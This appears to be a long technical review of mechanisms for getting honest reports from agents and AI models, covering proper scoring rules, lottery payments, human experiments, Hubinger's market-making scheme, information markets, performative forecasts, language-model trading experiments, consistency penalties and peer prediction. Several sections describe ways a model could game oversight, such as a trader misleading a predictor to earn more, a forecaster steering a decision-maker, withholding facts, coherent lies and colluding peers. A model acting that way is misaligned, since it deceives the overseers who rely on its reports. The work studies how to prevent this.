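One might hope for a cleverer schedule of payments that makes honesty best whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Liu and Saona show how little such a schedule could achieve. They consider agents with exponential utility, −e^(−θ*z*) for a payment *z*, where a larger θ means more risk aversion, and ask which rules are proper for every positive θ. Apart from rules that ignore the report, only one kind qualifies. It pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome that the agent called more likely happens, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. Reports of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 all earn the same, so the agent has a reason to reveal which outcome it thinks more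 likely but no reason to reveal how likely. (Reports of exactly 0 or 1 may carry an extra penalty if they turn out wrong.)

The proof considers what happens as θ grows without limit. The agent then cares only about the worst payment a report can bring, so all reports strictly between 0 and 1 must have the same worst payment. If two of them pay this worst amount in the same state, they must also pay the same in the other state, because otherwise every agent would choose the one that pays more. This leaves at most two pairs of payments. An extremely risk-averse agent chooses the pair that makes the worst payment less likely, so it switches at a belief of one half. Less risk-averse agents switch at the same point only if the higher payment is the same in both pairs.

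Liu and Saona cite a broader 2011 result by Nicolas Lambert on agents who assign definite probabilities to events but need not maximise expected utility. If payments depend only on the report and whether the event occurs, a mechanism that is truthful for broad classes of such agents can generally reveal only whether the event is more likely than not. To obtain exact probabilities, the designer has to randomise the payment.

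Coarse rules can reward effort better. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and can do research that will move its belief to 0.75 or 0.25. Under the quadratic rule, the research raises a risk-neutral agent's expected payment from 75 to 81.25, so the agent will do it if it costs less than 6.25. Under a rule that pays 100 for naming the right outcome and nothing otherwise, the research raises the expected payment from 50 to 75, so the agent will do it if it costs less than 25. Liu and Saona prove that, when payments have fixed upper and lower limits, there is always a rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate while treating all reports on the same side of the starting belief alike.

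### Correcting for a known utility function

If the designer knows the agent's utility function *u*, he can correct for its curvature by taking a proper scoring rule and paying the amount whose utility equals the score. The agent's expected utility then equals its expected score, which it maximises by reporting the probability it believes. For the agent with square-root utility, the designer pays the square of the score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a report of 0.75 scores 0.9375 if the event happens and 0.4375 if it doesn't, so he pays about 0.879 or 0.191, which give the agent utilities equal to the original scores.

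The correction depends on how accurately the designer knows *u*. If he pays squared scores to a risk-neutral agent, that agent behaves like the risk-seeking one in the table and reports certainty when its belief is 0.75. The correction does nothing for Ruth, whose utility is already linear. She misreports because of how she weights probabilities, and a designer would have to estimate those weights separately.

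### Paying in chances of a prize

A more robust fix is to pay the agent in lottery tickets, so that its score sets its probability of winning a fixed prize. An agent that believes an event has a 75% chance of happening, and says so, has a 93.75% chance of winning the prize if the event happens and a 43.75% chance if it does not. Cedric Smith proposed paying in tickets in 1961, and economists combined the idea with the quadratic rule in the late 1980s. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gives the general version, in which the designer computes the forecast's error, draws a random number, and pays the prize if the error is smaller than that number.

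The agent's overall chance of winning is

*q*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *q*)[1 − *r*²],

which is the expected quadratic score again, divided by 100. Truth maximises it. By the two-prize result, tickets therefore replace risk neutrality with reduction and stochastic dominance. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, derive this for rank-dependent agents too. Ruth, who reports 0.60 for money, reports 0.75 for tickets if she reduces.

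If she does not reduce compound lotteries, paying her in lottery tickets no longer guarantees that honest reporting is her best choice. For example, if she replaces each ticket with its certainty equivalent and spreads her weights evenly within each quarter, her best report is about 0.71.

Edi Karni's 2009 mechanism avoids even this error. The agent reports *r*, and the designer draws a number *z* between 0 and 1. If *z* is below *r*, the agent wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise it wins with probability *z*. By reporting *r*, the agent answers a list of questions, as it does when it states a price in the random-offer method. Here the questions have the form "would you rather bet on the event or take a chance *z* of the prize?" Ruth reports her true probability *q* whether or not she reduces. If she reduces, she maximises her overall chance of winning, *qr* + (1 − *r*²)/2, by reporting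 *r* = *q*. If she takes the questions one at a time, she picks the better chance on each, which also leads her to report *q*.

A scheme with only two final outcomes is not necessarily truthful. A contest that gives one prize to the best forecaster also has two outcomes for each entrant, but *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows why it encourages exaggeration. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict basketball results said that he modelled his competitors' likely entries and then searched for the submission most likely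 to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can make truthful reporting strictly the best strategy. Their design awards the prize by a lottery in which each forecaster's score is her probability of winning.

### Tests with people

Experiments on ticket payments have produced conflicting results. In *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior* (1995; journal version 1999), Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink paid one group in money and another in tickets for choosing between lotteries and valuing them. The ticket group departed further from risk neutrality, and the gap grew when subjects could easily look up each lottery's expected value. Experimenters largely stopped using tickets after this.

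Harrison and his co-authors argued that earlier tests had mixed the effect of tickets with other complications. They ran a simpler experiment in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* (2012) and found a significant shift towards risk neutrality. They then tested forecasts. Subjects briefly saw a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and reported how likely a red draw was. The quadratic rule paid 68 of them up to $50 in money and gave the other 70 a chance of winning $50. Risk aversion should pull the money group's reports towards 50%, and they were on average 14.2 percentage points from that figure, compared with 18.7 in the ticket group. The ticket group's reports were also closer to the true share of red balls, missing it by 12.8 points compared with 15.2 in the money group. Each subject answered only one question, so the experiment provides little evidence about people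 who answer many.

*The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Oechssler and Sofianos, 2019) found no such benefit with 119 subjects in Heidelberg. Each token gave a 1% chance of winning €5. In one task, subjects chose among four coin tosses. One was safe and paid 38 tokens either way. Another paid 72 or 16, which gives a 44% chance of the prize, the highest available, but only 34% of subjects chose it. In a second task, a list of ten choices, 17% switched options at the row that maximises the chance of winning. Only 11 of the 110 subjects with usable answers got both tasks right. The results were similar to those of earlier studies in the same laboratory that had paid money. A later version of the study, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), also found that fewer than half of participants acted as if risk neutral.

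The most informative test is by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, because they knew what an honest report would be. They told subjects the probability that a random draw would select a red urn, for example 80%, and asked for the chance that it had. Subjects had only to repeat the number. The binarized quadratic rule gave them a chance at $8, and all groups heard that accurate reports would maximise that chance. About 60 subjects in each group saw different amounts of detail:

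| What subjects saw | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No figures for the chances of winning | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

People reported less honestly when they knew the incentives. In a further group that learned its chances of winning only from feedback after each round, false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Fully informed subjects tended to err towards 50%, a report that gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the draw selects. One participant wrote that staying at 50% seemed the best way to make money. Moving a report towards 50% can lower the chance of winning only slightly. If the true probability is 80%, an honest report gives an 84% chance of winning,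 and a report of 70% gives 83%.

The calculator did the reduction for the subjects, so its effect gives a rough measure of how much the failure of that axiom matters. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports to it, 37% to some other feature of the incentives, and the rest to the task itself. The split is imprecise because the calculator's effect was only marginally significant. The 37% may reflect hedging, where subjects accept a slightly lower chance of winning in the likely case in exchange for a much higher chance in the unlikely one. Attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. In a separate test, 162 participants chose directly among the underlying pairs of lottery tickets, with no mention of beliefs, and most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*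 confirms the pull towards 50%, but it reanalyses the original data, so it does not show that new subjects would behave the same way.

These findings are compatible with those of Harrison and his co-authors, because tickets can produce better reports than money and still leave many people misreporting. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less, such as which outcome is more likely or whether a probability exceeds 30%, so that a false answer lowers the expected reward by more. Liu and Saona's theorem supports this suggestion, since "which outcome is more likely?" is the one question that money payments can get people to answer truthfully at every level of risk aversion.

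### A stake in the event

Paying in money and paying in lottery tickets both also assume that the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not the event happens. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that binarized scoring rules need this assumption, and that ordinary scoring rules need both it and risk neutrality.

Suppose winning the prize is worth *v*₁ to the agent if the event happens and *v*₀ if it does not. An expected-utility maximiser facing the binarized quadratic rule then reports

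*r* = *qv*₁ / (*qv*₁ + (1 − *q*)*v*₀).

A party supporter who thinks the election is a toss-up, but would enjoy the prize twice as much if her party wins, will report a probability of two thirds. She makes the same choices as someone who believes two thirds and has no stake, so nobody can tell the two apart from their bets on the election. By contrast, an investor with shares in a project may value extra money more if the project fails, and will then understate its chance of success.

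Wanting the event to happen does not distort the report, provided that the prize is worth the same whether or not it happens and the report does not influence the event. Under these conditions, the supporter still does best by stating her true belief, even if she badly wants victory.

Tsakas proposes a way to detect the distortion. After the forecast, the overseer offers the agent a choice between two coin tosses involving the prize and an action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to the party's campaign. In the first toss, heads brings both the prize and the donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. If the prize is worth more to the agent after a victory, it picks the first toss to get the prize and the donation together, which reveals that its forecast was too high. Picking the second toss reveals a forecast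 that was too low, and indifference indicates an honest one. The inference assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so an overseer who uses this test loses part of the benefit of paying in tickets.

None of these payments guarantees honesty from an agent whose forecast can change the outcome, as when a model predicts the opinion of a judge who will read the prediction.

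## Market schemes: rewarding whoever moves the judge's forecast

A forecast of a judge's opinion is at the centre of *AI safety via market making*, the scheme that Hubinger proposed in 2020. It has three participants: a human judge, a predictor and a trader. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a bridge design is safe, training works like this:

1. The predictor forecasts the probability that the judge will give to "yes" at the end.
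2. The trader sees the forecast and writes an argument that will move the judge as far from it as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its forecast. The trader's reward for the round is the size of the revision.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and states a final probability. The predictor's reward depends on how close its forecasts came to it.

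The developers then keep the predictor and discard the trader.

The name comes from an analogy with someone who can bet on a proposition and also change how likely it is. Suppose a "yes" share, which pays $1 if the proposition is true, costs 60 cents. If she can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.9, she buys "yes" shares first and makes 50% on average. If she can lower it to 0.3, she buys "no" shares at 40 cents and makes 75% on average. She profits by moving the probability away from the price in either direction, so a stable price suggests that nobody can do so. In Hubinger's scheme, the bets are on the judge's opinion, and arguments are the actions that change it.

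### What a stable forecast establishes

If a skilled trader cannot move the forecast, the forecast should match what the judge would believe after hearing every relevant argument. But the judge could still be wrong about whether the bridge is safe. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may convince people more than true ones. He hopes to reduce the problem by letting the trader question and inspect earlier versions of itself, so that it earns reward by exposing its own lies.

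A commenter on the post objected that market making also demands more of the judge than debate, because she has to reach the right conclusion herself rather than just recognise the better of two arguments. Hubinger's answer is to let the trader cite the predictor's other forecasts as evidence. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the sum of a long list. The trader tells her that the predictor gives 30 for the first half and 12 for the second, and she checks that the total is 42. If the predictor is right about single numbers, the trader can correct any error about pairs, then about groups of four, and so on up to the full list.

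In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extends this idea and proves that the scheme can answer questions far too hard for the judge alone. The proof assumes that the predictor is already optimal and that the judge considers only arguments in a few approved forms. Outside mathematics, it is often unclear which claims are simpler than others, and the arguments can become circular. A trader might defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a forecast that 2 + 5 = 8, then defend that forecast by citing "8 − 5 = 2".

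The forecast may also never settle. Suppose the judge wants to know how many coins in a large set landed heads. She sees only the coins that the trader shows her, and counts each of the others as half a head. If the trader always reveals every coin, the predictor learns to give the true count immediately, and the trader earns nothing. The trader earns more by revealing coins only some of the time, because the predictor then cannot foresee the judge's estimate. Hubinger replies that his scheme requires a *myopic* trader, which treats the predictor as fixed and picks the argument that earns it the most in the current round.

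Myopia also matters for a simpler reason. A patient trader facing a naive predictor could earn more by misleading it first. Suppose the forecast is 0.5, and an honest argument would move it to 0.9, for a reward of 0.4. The trader could instead use a misleading argument to lower the forecast to 0.2, earning 0.3, and then refute that argument to raise the forecast to 0.9, earning another 0.7, for a total of 1.0.

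Hubinger does not discuss how the two models must rank uncertain rewards, but the requirement follows from the rules. At a stable forecast, no argument earns the trader any reward. If an argument had even a small chance of moving the forecast, it would earn more reward than silence in some cases and never less, so a trader that respects dominance would use it, whatever its attitude to risk.

The predictor needs to be risk-neutral only if it cannot foresee the judge's final opinion. Suppose it gives a 75% chance that her final opinion will be 0.9 and a 25% chance that it will be 0.3, and its reward is 100 points minus 100 times the squared error. A risk-neutral predictor forecasts the average, 0.75, which earns 97.75 points in the first case and 79.75 in the second. An extremely cautious one forecasts 0.6, which earns 91 points in either case.

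### Sellers who leave out the second fact

A judge can also go wrong because nobody tells her something relevant. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer forecasts an event. Her payoff is the logarithm of the probability she gave the actual outcome. She starts at 10%. The seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise her forecast to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. The event might be a firm's bankruptcy. The first fact might be that the firm missed a loan payment, and the second might be that the bank had made an error.

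If the event happens, the first fact alone improves the buyer's score by log 0.4 − log 0.1 = log 4, while the two facts together improve it by only log 2. A seller paid according to the buyer's gain therefore keeps the second fact secret. The seller has the same incentive if the payment is based on the gain the buyer expects after reading the information, which is 0.31 for the first fact alone and 0.04 for both, in natural logarithms. But anyone who knew both facts would expect the first one alone to lower the buyer's score by 0.05.

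Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh offer one remedy for buyers and another for training. The remedy for buyers builds on an earlier design in which a language model reads the information on offer and decides what to buy for its principal. In their recursive version, the model can consult another market about what to buy, and so on to a fixed depth. The deepest purchases are made first, and each later decision uses everything bought so far and takes account of the decisions still to come.

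The protocol has to pass information from its deeper levels up to the final decision. Suppose someone learns that raw legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and learns at a deeper level that boiling makes legumes safe. If she can use the deeper fact only to decide which other information to buy, she will eat rice when boiled legumes would have been better.

Their optimality theorem shows that the protocol maximises the buyer's expected utility after subtracting prices, calculated before she sees any offers. The comparison covers every protocol in which each decision uses only the offers visible at that stage and the information already bought. The proof takes a rival protocol and replaces its decisions, one level at a time, with the choice that maximises expected utility at that point, and no replacement lowers her expected utility before offers are seen.

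This step requires the buyer to satisfy independence. If Ruth reduces compound lotteries, she may want to commit in advance to a choice she would later reject. In that case, making the best choice at each stage does not give her the best overall plan.

The second remedy, the marginal value mechanism, generalises market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model take turns adding information. After the last turn, the judge uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision, and rewards each copy with that amount minus the cost of the information. In the bankruptcy example, if one copy revealed only the missed payment and another then revealed the bank's error, the first would lose 0.05 and the second would earn 0.09. The first copy does better by revealing both facts itself, which earns it 0.04.

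In equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. It chooses whichever such information looks most valuable to the judge, which may not be the most useful thing it knows. For example, if a true fact would improve the judge's decision, but another copy could cheaply cast doubt on it and answering the doubt would cost 100, the first copy keeps the fact to itself. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh conclude that the mechanism "remains imperfect", and hope to prove that the judge's loss never exceeds some measure of the cost of defending the correct information.

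### A price that stops short of the trader's belief

Markets that pay according to real events depend more on risk neutrality. In the most common automated design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *p*′ receives *b* log(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and *b* log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it does not, where *b* is a constant. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) explains, each trader in effect collects her own score and pays the previous trader's. Because the score is proper, a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade moves the price to her own belief.

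*Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues, 2014) shows that a risk-averse trader with exponential utility moves the logarithm of the odds only 1/(1 + *a*) of the way to her belief, where *a* is her risk aversion. Suppose the price is 0.5, she believes 0.9, and *a* is 1. The odds are 1 to 1 at the current price and 9 to 1 at her belief. Halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is 3 to 1, so she stops at a price of 0.75. Moving the price to 0.9 would win her 0.59 or lose her 1.61, a gamble she values no more than not trading.

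Further rounds with the same trader would not close the gap. She now holds shares that pay if the event happens, so she behaves like a newcomer who puts the probability at 0.75 and does not move the price. A second trader who shared her actual belief and her caution would raise it to 0.84.

The table compares the assumptions of these arguments. A *common prior* means that everyone starts from the same probabilities before receiving private information.

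| Argument | Beliefs | Ranking of uncertain rewards | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Predictor can foresee the judge's reaction | Dominance, plus risk neutrality for the predictor if the judge's reaction is uncertain | Both models ignore later rewards |
| Recursive purchases | Common prior | Buyer maximises expected utility, less prices | Buyer plans for all of them |
| Marginal value mechanism | Common prior, and all copies know the same things | Judge maximises expected utility, and the reward is linear in her estimate | Each copy foresees later replies |
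| Market price equals belief | Trader does not learn from the price | Risk neutrality, with payment linear in the score and no budget limit | Trader ignores them |

Market making thus needs a trader that does not plan ahead, while its generalisation needs copies that can foresee replies. A copy that cannot foresee the reply about the bank's error has no reason to mention it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

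If the judge sees the predictor's forecast of her opinion, a forecast of 99% may persuade her and so come true. Hubinger wants a predictor that forecasts as if its output had no influence. Ordinary scoring rules work against this because they give higher scores on average when outcomes are easier to predict, so a predictor with influence gains by making outcomes more predictable.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is wrong because it triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, but the hospital then withholds the extra care and the patient's risk of death stays at 90%.

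The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the better treatment. But it can check only the forecast for the treatment it gives. If the forecaster is honest about both, the hospital gives extra care, and the forecaster's expected score under the quadratic rule is 84. If the forecaster falsely claims that extra care raises the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the forecaster's honest forecast of 90% without extra care has an expected score of 91. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with one forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best.

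Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each with her own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, if both tell the same lie about extra care, both get zero. If one switches to the true 20% and the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast for each treatment, the patient gets the care, and the honest forecaster gains 56 points on average while the other loses 56. Forecasters no longer gain by steering the hospital towards a predictable outcome, because this raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes her preferred action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. He also proves that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes.

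The theorem requires independence only of the decision-maker, and only if she averages the forecasts of two agents. If she instead uses the most favourable forecast for each action, she needs only a complete and consistent ranking. The forecasters must all maximise their expected score and know the true probabilities.

Hudson considers only risk-neutral forecasters, but ordinary risk aversion is fairly harmless. If the other forecaster is honest, matching her report guarantees a score of zero, and any other report is a gamble that loses on average. If both report the same false number, any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will prefer to move a small enough step towards the truth, because such agents are almost risk neutral about very small stakes. However, a strongly risk-seeking forecaster may gamble even against an honest one.

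Agents like Ruth cause a different problem. Suppose an event has a 75% probability and two such agents both report 60%. If one of them moves to 70%, she gains 7 points if the event happens and loses 13 if it does not. She would gain 2 points on average, but she gives the bad case a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.25, so she values the move at −1. Neither agent moves from 60%, or from any other shared report up to 75%, so honesty is no longer the only equilibrium.

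Rewarding forecasters with lottery tickets would help here as well. If scores lie between 0 and 1, two forecasters could compete for a single prize, each with a chance of winning equal to one half plus half the difference between their scores (hers minus the other's). It would then be enough to assume that forecasters satisfy reduction of compound lotteries and stochastic dominance.

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on ordinary scores learned to steer the decision-maker, and her utility soon stopped rising. Zero-sum training prevented this and also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. The forecasters were copies or slight variants of one network, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasters with very different information.

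### Markets among language models

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making with 16 language models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model played both predictor and trader. It made at most ten forecasts, stopping early if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. They then compared the accuracy of the model's final answer with that of its first.

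The Qwen models improved most, by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the questions. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lost 1 point on questions about justice. The two open-weight GPT models became less accurate on four of the five question sets. Market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes brought larger improvements over a model's first answer.

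These results show that criticism can help a model correct itself, but they do not test the incentives. Gho and colleagues prompted the models to play their roles rather than training them on the rewards. The setup had no separate judge whose opinion the predictor had to forecast, and the evaluation assumed that both sides acted in good faith.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran markets in which three language models traded under the logarithmic rule and made profits or losses in play money. Each model received different evidence, and the combined evidence settled a yes-or-no question. In 1,772 markets with models available in January 2026, the median final price of the correct answer was almost 1 on the two easier kinds of problem, 0.73 on a harder kind and 0.5 on the hardest. In April, stronger models did better on all but the hardest kind, where fewer markets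 strongly favored the wrong answer and more ended near 0.5. A price near 0.5 could mean that the traders didn't know the answer or that they were cautious, since either would keep them from moving the price.

Telling the models to maximise their profit over all rounds, instead of the current one, made no detectable difference. They revealed more of their evidence in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds, and Galanis concludes that they could not plan ahead. Market making would benefit from such short-sighted traders, but an oversight protocol cannot safely rely on a weakness of early 2026 models. Short-sightedness also did not make the models forthcoming. In 99% of markets, their public comments were on average shorter than their private reasoning. Length alone is weak evidence of concealment, but a separate check also found that the comments revealed little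 about each trader's evidence in the opening rounds.

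## Consistency checks and peer prediction: honesty without a known answer

For many questions, nobody will learn the answer in time to use it to reward a model. Examples are whether a bridge will last fifty years and whether a long proof contains a mistake. A scoring rule doesn't work here because there is no known outcome to score the model's answer against. The overseer can still compare the model's answers with one another or with those of other models.

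### The sure-loss penalty

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a bridge will last fifty years and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. At least one answer must be wrong, and the overseer can see this without knowing anything about bridges.

Bruno de Finetti measured such errors with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and the model will buy or sell it at a price equal to its stated probability. The model then buys a ticket on *A* for 60 cents and a ticket on not-*A* for 50 cents. Only one of them pays out, so the model spends $1.10 to get back $1 and loses 10 cents whatever happens to the bridge. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

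By de Finetti's theorem, no Dutch book exists against the probabilities stated for a finite collection of events if and only if they are *coherent*, meaning that they all agree with some single probability measure. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because every bet has an average payoff of zero under that measure. Any package of bets therefore also averages zero, so it cannot lose in every case.

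Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the theorem to evaluate and train language models. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's stated probability for event *i*, and let *b*ᵢ be a bettor's stake on it, which is negative if he bets against it. His profit in state ω is

Π(ω) = Σ *b*ᵢ × (1ᵢ(ω) − *p*ᵢ),

where 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event *i* happens in that state and 0 otherwise. The penalty *L* is the largest profit he can guarantee when the sizes of his stakes add up to at most one. In the bridge example, he stakes half a unit against each event. If the bridge lasts, he loses 0.20 on one bet and gains 0.25 on the other. If it doesn't, he gains 0.30 and loses 0.25. He makes 0.05 either way, and no other stakes guarantee more, so the model loses 0.05 per unit of total stake.

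By linear-programming duality, *L* is also the smallest change that makes the answers coherent, measured by the answer that moves furthest. Here, changing 60% to 55% and 50% to 45% is enough.

A computer can calculate *L* quickly from the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions. Andrews emphasises that the test is complete, meaning that if *L* is zero, no further check of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

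### Coherent answers can be false

*L* doesn't depend on whether the bridge lasts. A model that privately gives it a 20% chance can answer 90% and 10% and incur no penalty. Andrews accepts this limit and recommends the penalty only as a supplement to other training signals.

An honest model can also incur the penalty. If its real opinions are 60% and 50%, reporting them brings a penalty of 0.05, which it can avoid by changing either answer.

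Mathematical questions make this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* considers someone who must post odds on a statement she knows is either logically true or logically false. Even odds may describe her evidence best, but they expose her to a sure loss, because a coherent agent gives logical truths a probability of 1 and logical falsehoods 0. If she posts 1 or 0, she at least has a chance of being right. A consistency penalty on such statements would therefore favour a confident guess over an honest admission of doubt.

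### The price of a package

De Finetti's bets involve a further assumption, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle: if an agent ought to pay *X* for one bet and *Y* for another, she ought to pay *X* + *Y* for both. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* cites an objection to this principle in a 1978 article by Henry Kyburg and a prominent version of that objection in Frederic Schick's "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986).

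Ruth shows how the Package Principle can fail. Suppose she gives *A* a 75% chance and not-*A* a 25% chance, which is coherent. Because she gives extra weight to bad outcomes, she values a $1 ticket on *A* at 60 cents and a $1 ticket on not-*A* at 25 cents. If the principle held, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 85 cents and collect $1. But she would refuse to sell both at that price, because together they pay $1 whether or not *A* is true, and so she values the pair at $1.

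Ruth violates the principle even though her utility is linear in money. Assuming linear utility, as some versions of the betting argument do, is therefore not enough to justify the principle. A risk-averse agent who maximises expected utility can also value the pair at more than the sum of its parts, because holding both tickets removes the risk of holding either one alone. An overseer who inferred beliefs from betting prices could therefore wrongly conclude that a coherent agent was contradicting itself.

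A penalty applied directly by the trainer avoids this problem. The trainer reads the two stated probabilities, calculates the penalty of 0.05 and subtracts it from the reward. The model doesn't have to decide whether to accept a package of bets. If nothing else in the reward depends on its answers, it only has to prefer more reward to less. Dominance is enough even when the trainer picks the questions at random, because fully coherent answers incur no penalty whichever questions are drawn. But this weak assumption guarantees only that the answers are coherent, not that they are honest.

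### Consistency checks on forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models with ten kinds of check. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker whose prices were the model's forecasts. If a model answers 60% to a question and 50% to its negation, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01, which they used as the threshold for failure.

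Their measure is stricter than Andrews's penalty when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, again ten points short of 100%, so *L* is still 0.05. But the trader's guaranteed profit rises to about 0.057, more than five times the threshold.

The questions came from prediction websites and news articles, and all had known outcomes. The table shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed five of the checks. It also shows the correlation between violations and forecasting error (average squared error) across forecasters, leaving out those that did worse than random guessing. In each pair of figures, the first is for the websites and the second for the news articles.

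| Check | What consistency requires | o1-mini failures | Correlation with error | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P* and not-*P* add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Same answer to a reworded question | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If *P* implies *Q*, *Q* is at least as likely | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 | Yes |
| Conditional | *P* times *Q*-given-*P* equals *P*-and-*Q* | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 | No |
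| Two-step conditional | The same with a third event | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 | No |

Across all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. This is partly because better models do better at both tasks. Even the error rate on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38.

A forecaster can also pass many checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that answers 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. By their definitions, it also passes four more. It fails the two conditional checks, which were the most closely correlated with accuracy in both sets of questions.

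They then tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its forecasts with consistent ones calculated from the trader's best bets. This reduced violations of the checks the program used, but it did not reliably reduce violations of other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. The evidence is limited because the method was expensive and they tried only a few versions, mostly with one check at a time.

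Later work trained models instead of correcting their answers afterwards. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts and found fewer violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, although they had not trained for consistency. Kim and colleagues (2026) trained on a self-consistency loss and reduced a related kind of incoherence, in which a model's beliefs drift as it generates further predictions. Training for accuracy can make a model more coherent, but an overseer who doesn't know the answers needs training for coherence to make the model more accurate, and there is less evidence for that.

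### Scoring an answer by a peer's answer

Consistency checks don't penalise a coherent lie, because the same model supplies all the answers. Peer prediction compares a model's answer with that of another agent with its own evidence. In the original 2005 method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, as Koren (2026) summarises it in *Theorist Toolbox*, each agent earns more the better her report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium even if nobody ever learns the truth.

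Suppose Alice and Bob inspect a design that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Each runs a separate test that gives a high result 80% of the time if the design is sound and a low result 80% of the time if it is faulty. After a high result, Alice believes with probability 0.8 that the design is sound. The probability that Bob's result is also high is therefore

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

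After a low result, the probability that Bob's result is high is only 0.32.

The overseer asks each of them only for the test result. If Alice reports "high", he treats this as a 68% forecast that Bob will report "high", and if she reports "low", he treats it as a 32% forecast. He then scores this forecast by the quadratic rule, which gives her 89.76 points if the two reports match and 53.76 if they differ.

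Suppose Bob is honest and Alice's result is high. If she reports it truthfully, she expects 0.68 × 89.76 + 0.32 × 53.76 = 78.24 points. If she lies, she expects 65.28. The same calculation applies to a low result, and to Bob if Alice is honest, so honesty is an equilibrium. Only two scores are possible, so the two-prize result applies, and reduction and stochastic dominance are enough.

The example requires a common prior. If Alice had been 90% sure beforehand that the design was sound, a low result would still leave her 69% sure that it is sound and 62% sure that Bob will report "high", so she would do better by reporting "high" too. The two results also have to be correlated. If Alice could learn nothing about Bob's result from her own, she would expect the same payment for either report and have no reason to be honest.

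### Agreeing without looking

If Bob says "high" whatever his test shows, Alice gets 89.76 points for saying "high" and 53.76 for saying "low", so she does better saying "high" whatever her own test shows. Always saying "high" is therefore another equilibrium, and it guarantees each of them 89.76 points, compared with an average of 78.24 for honesty.

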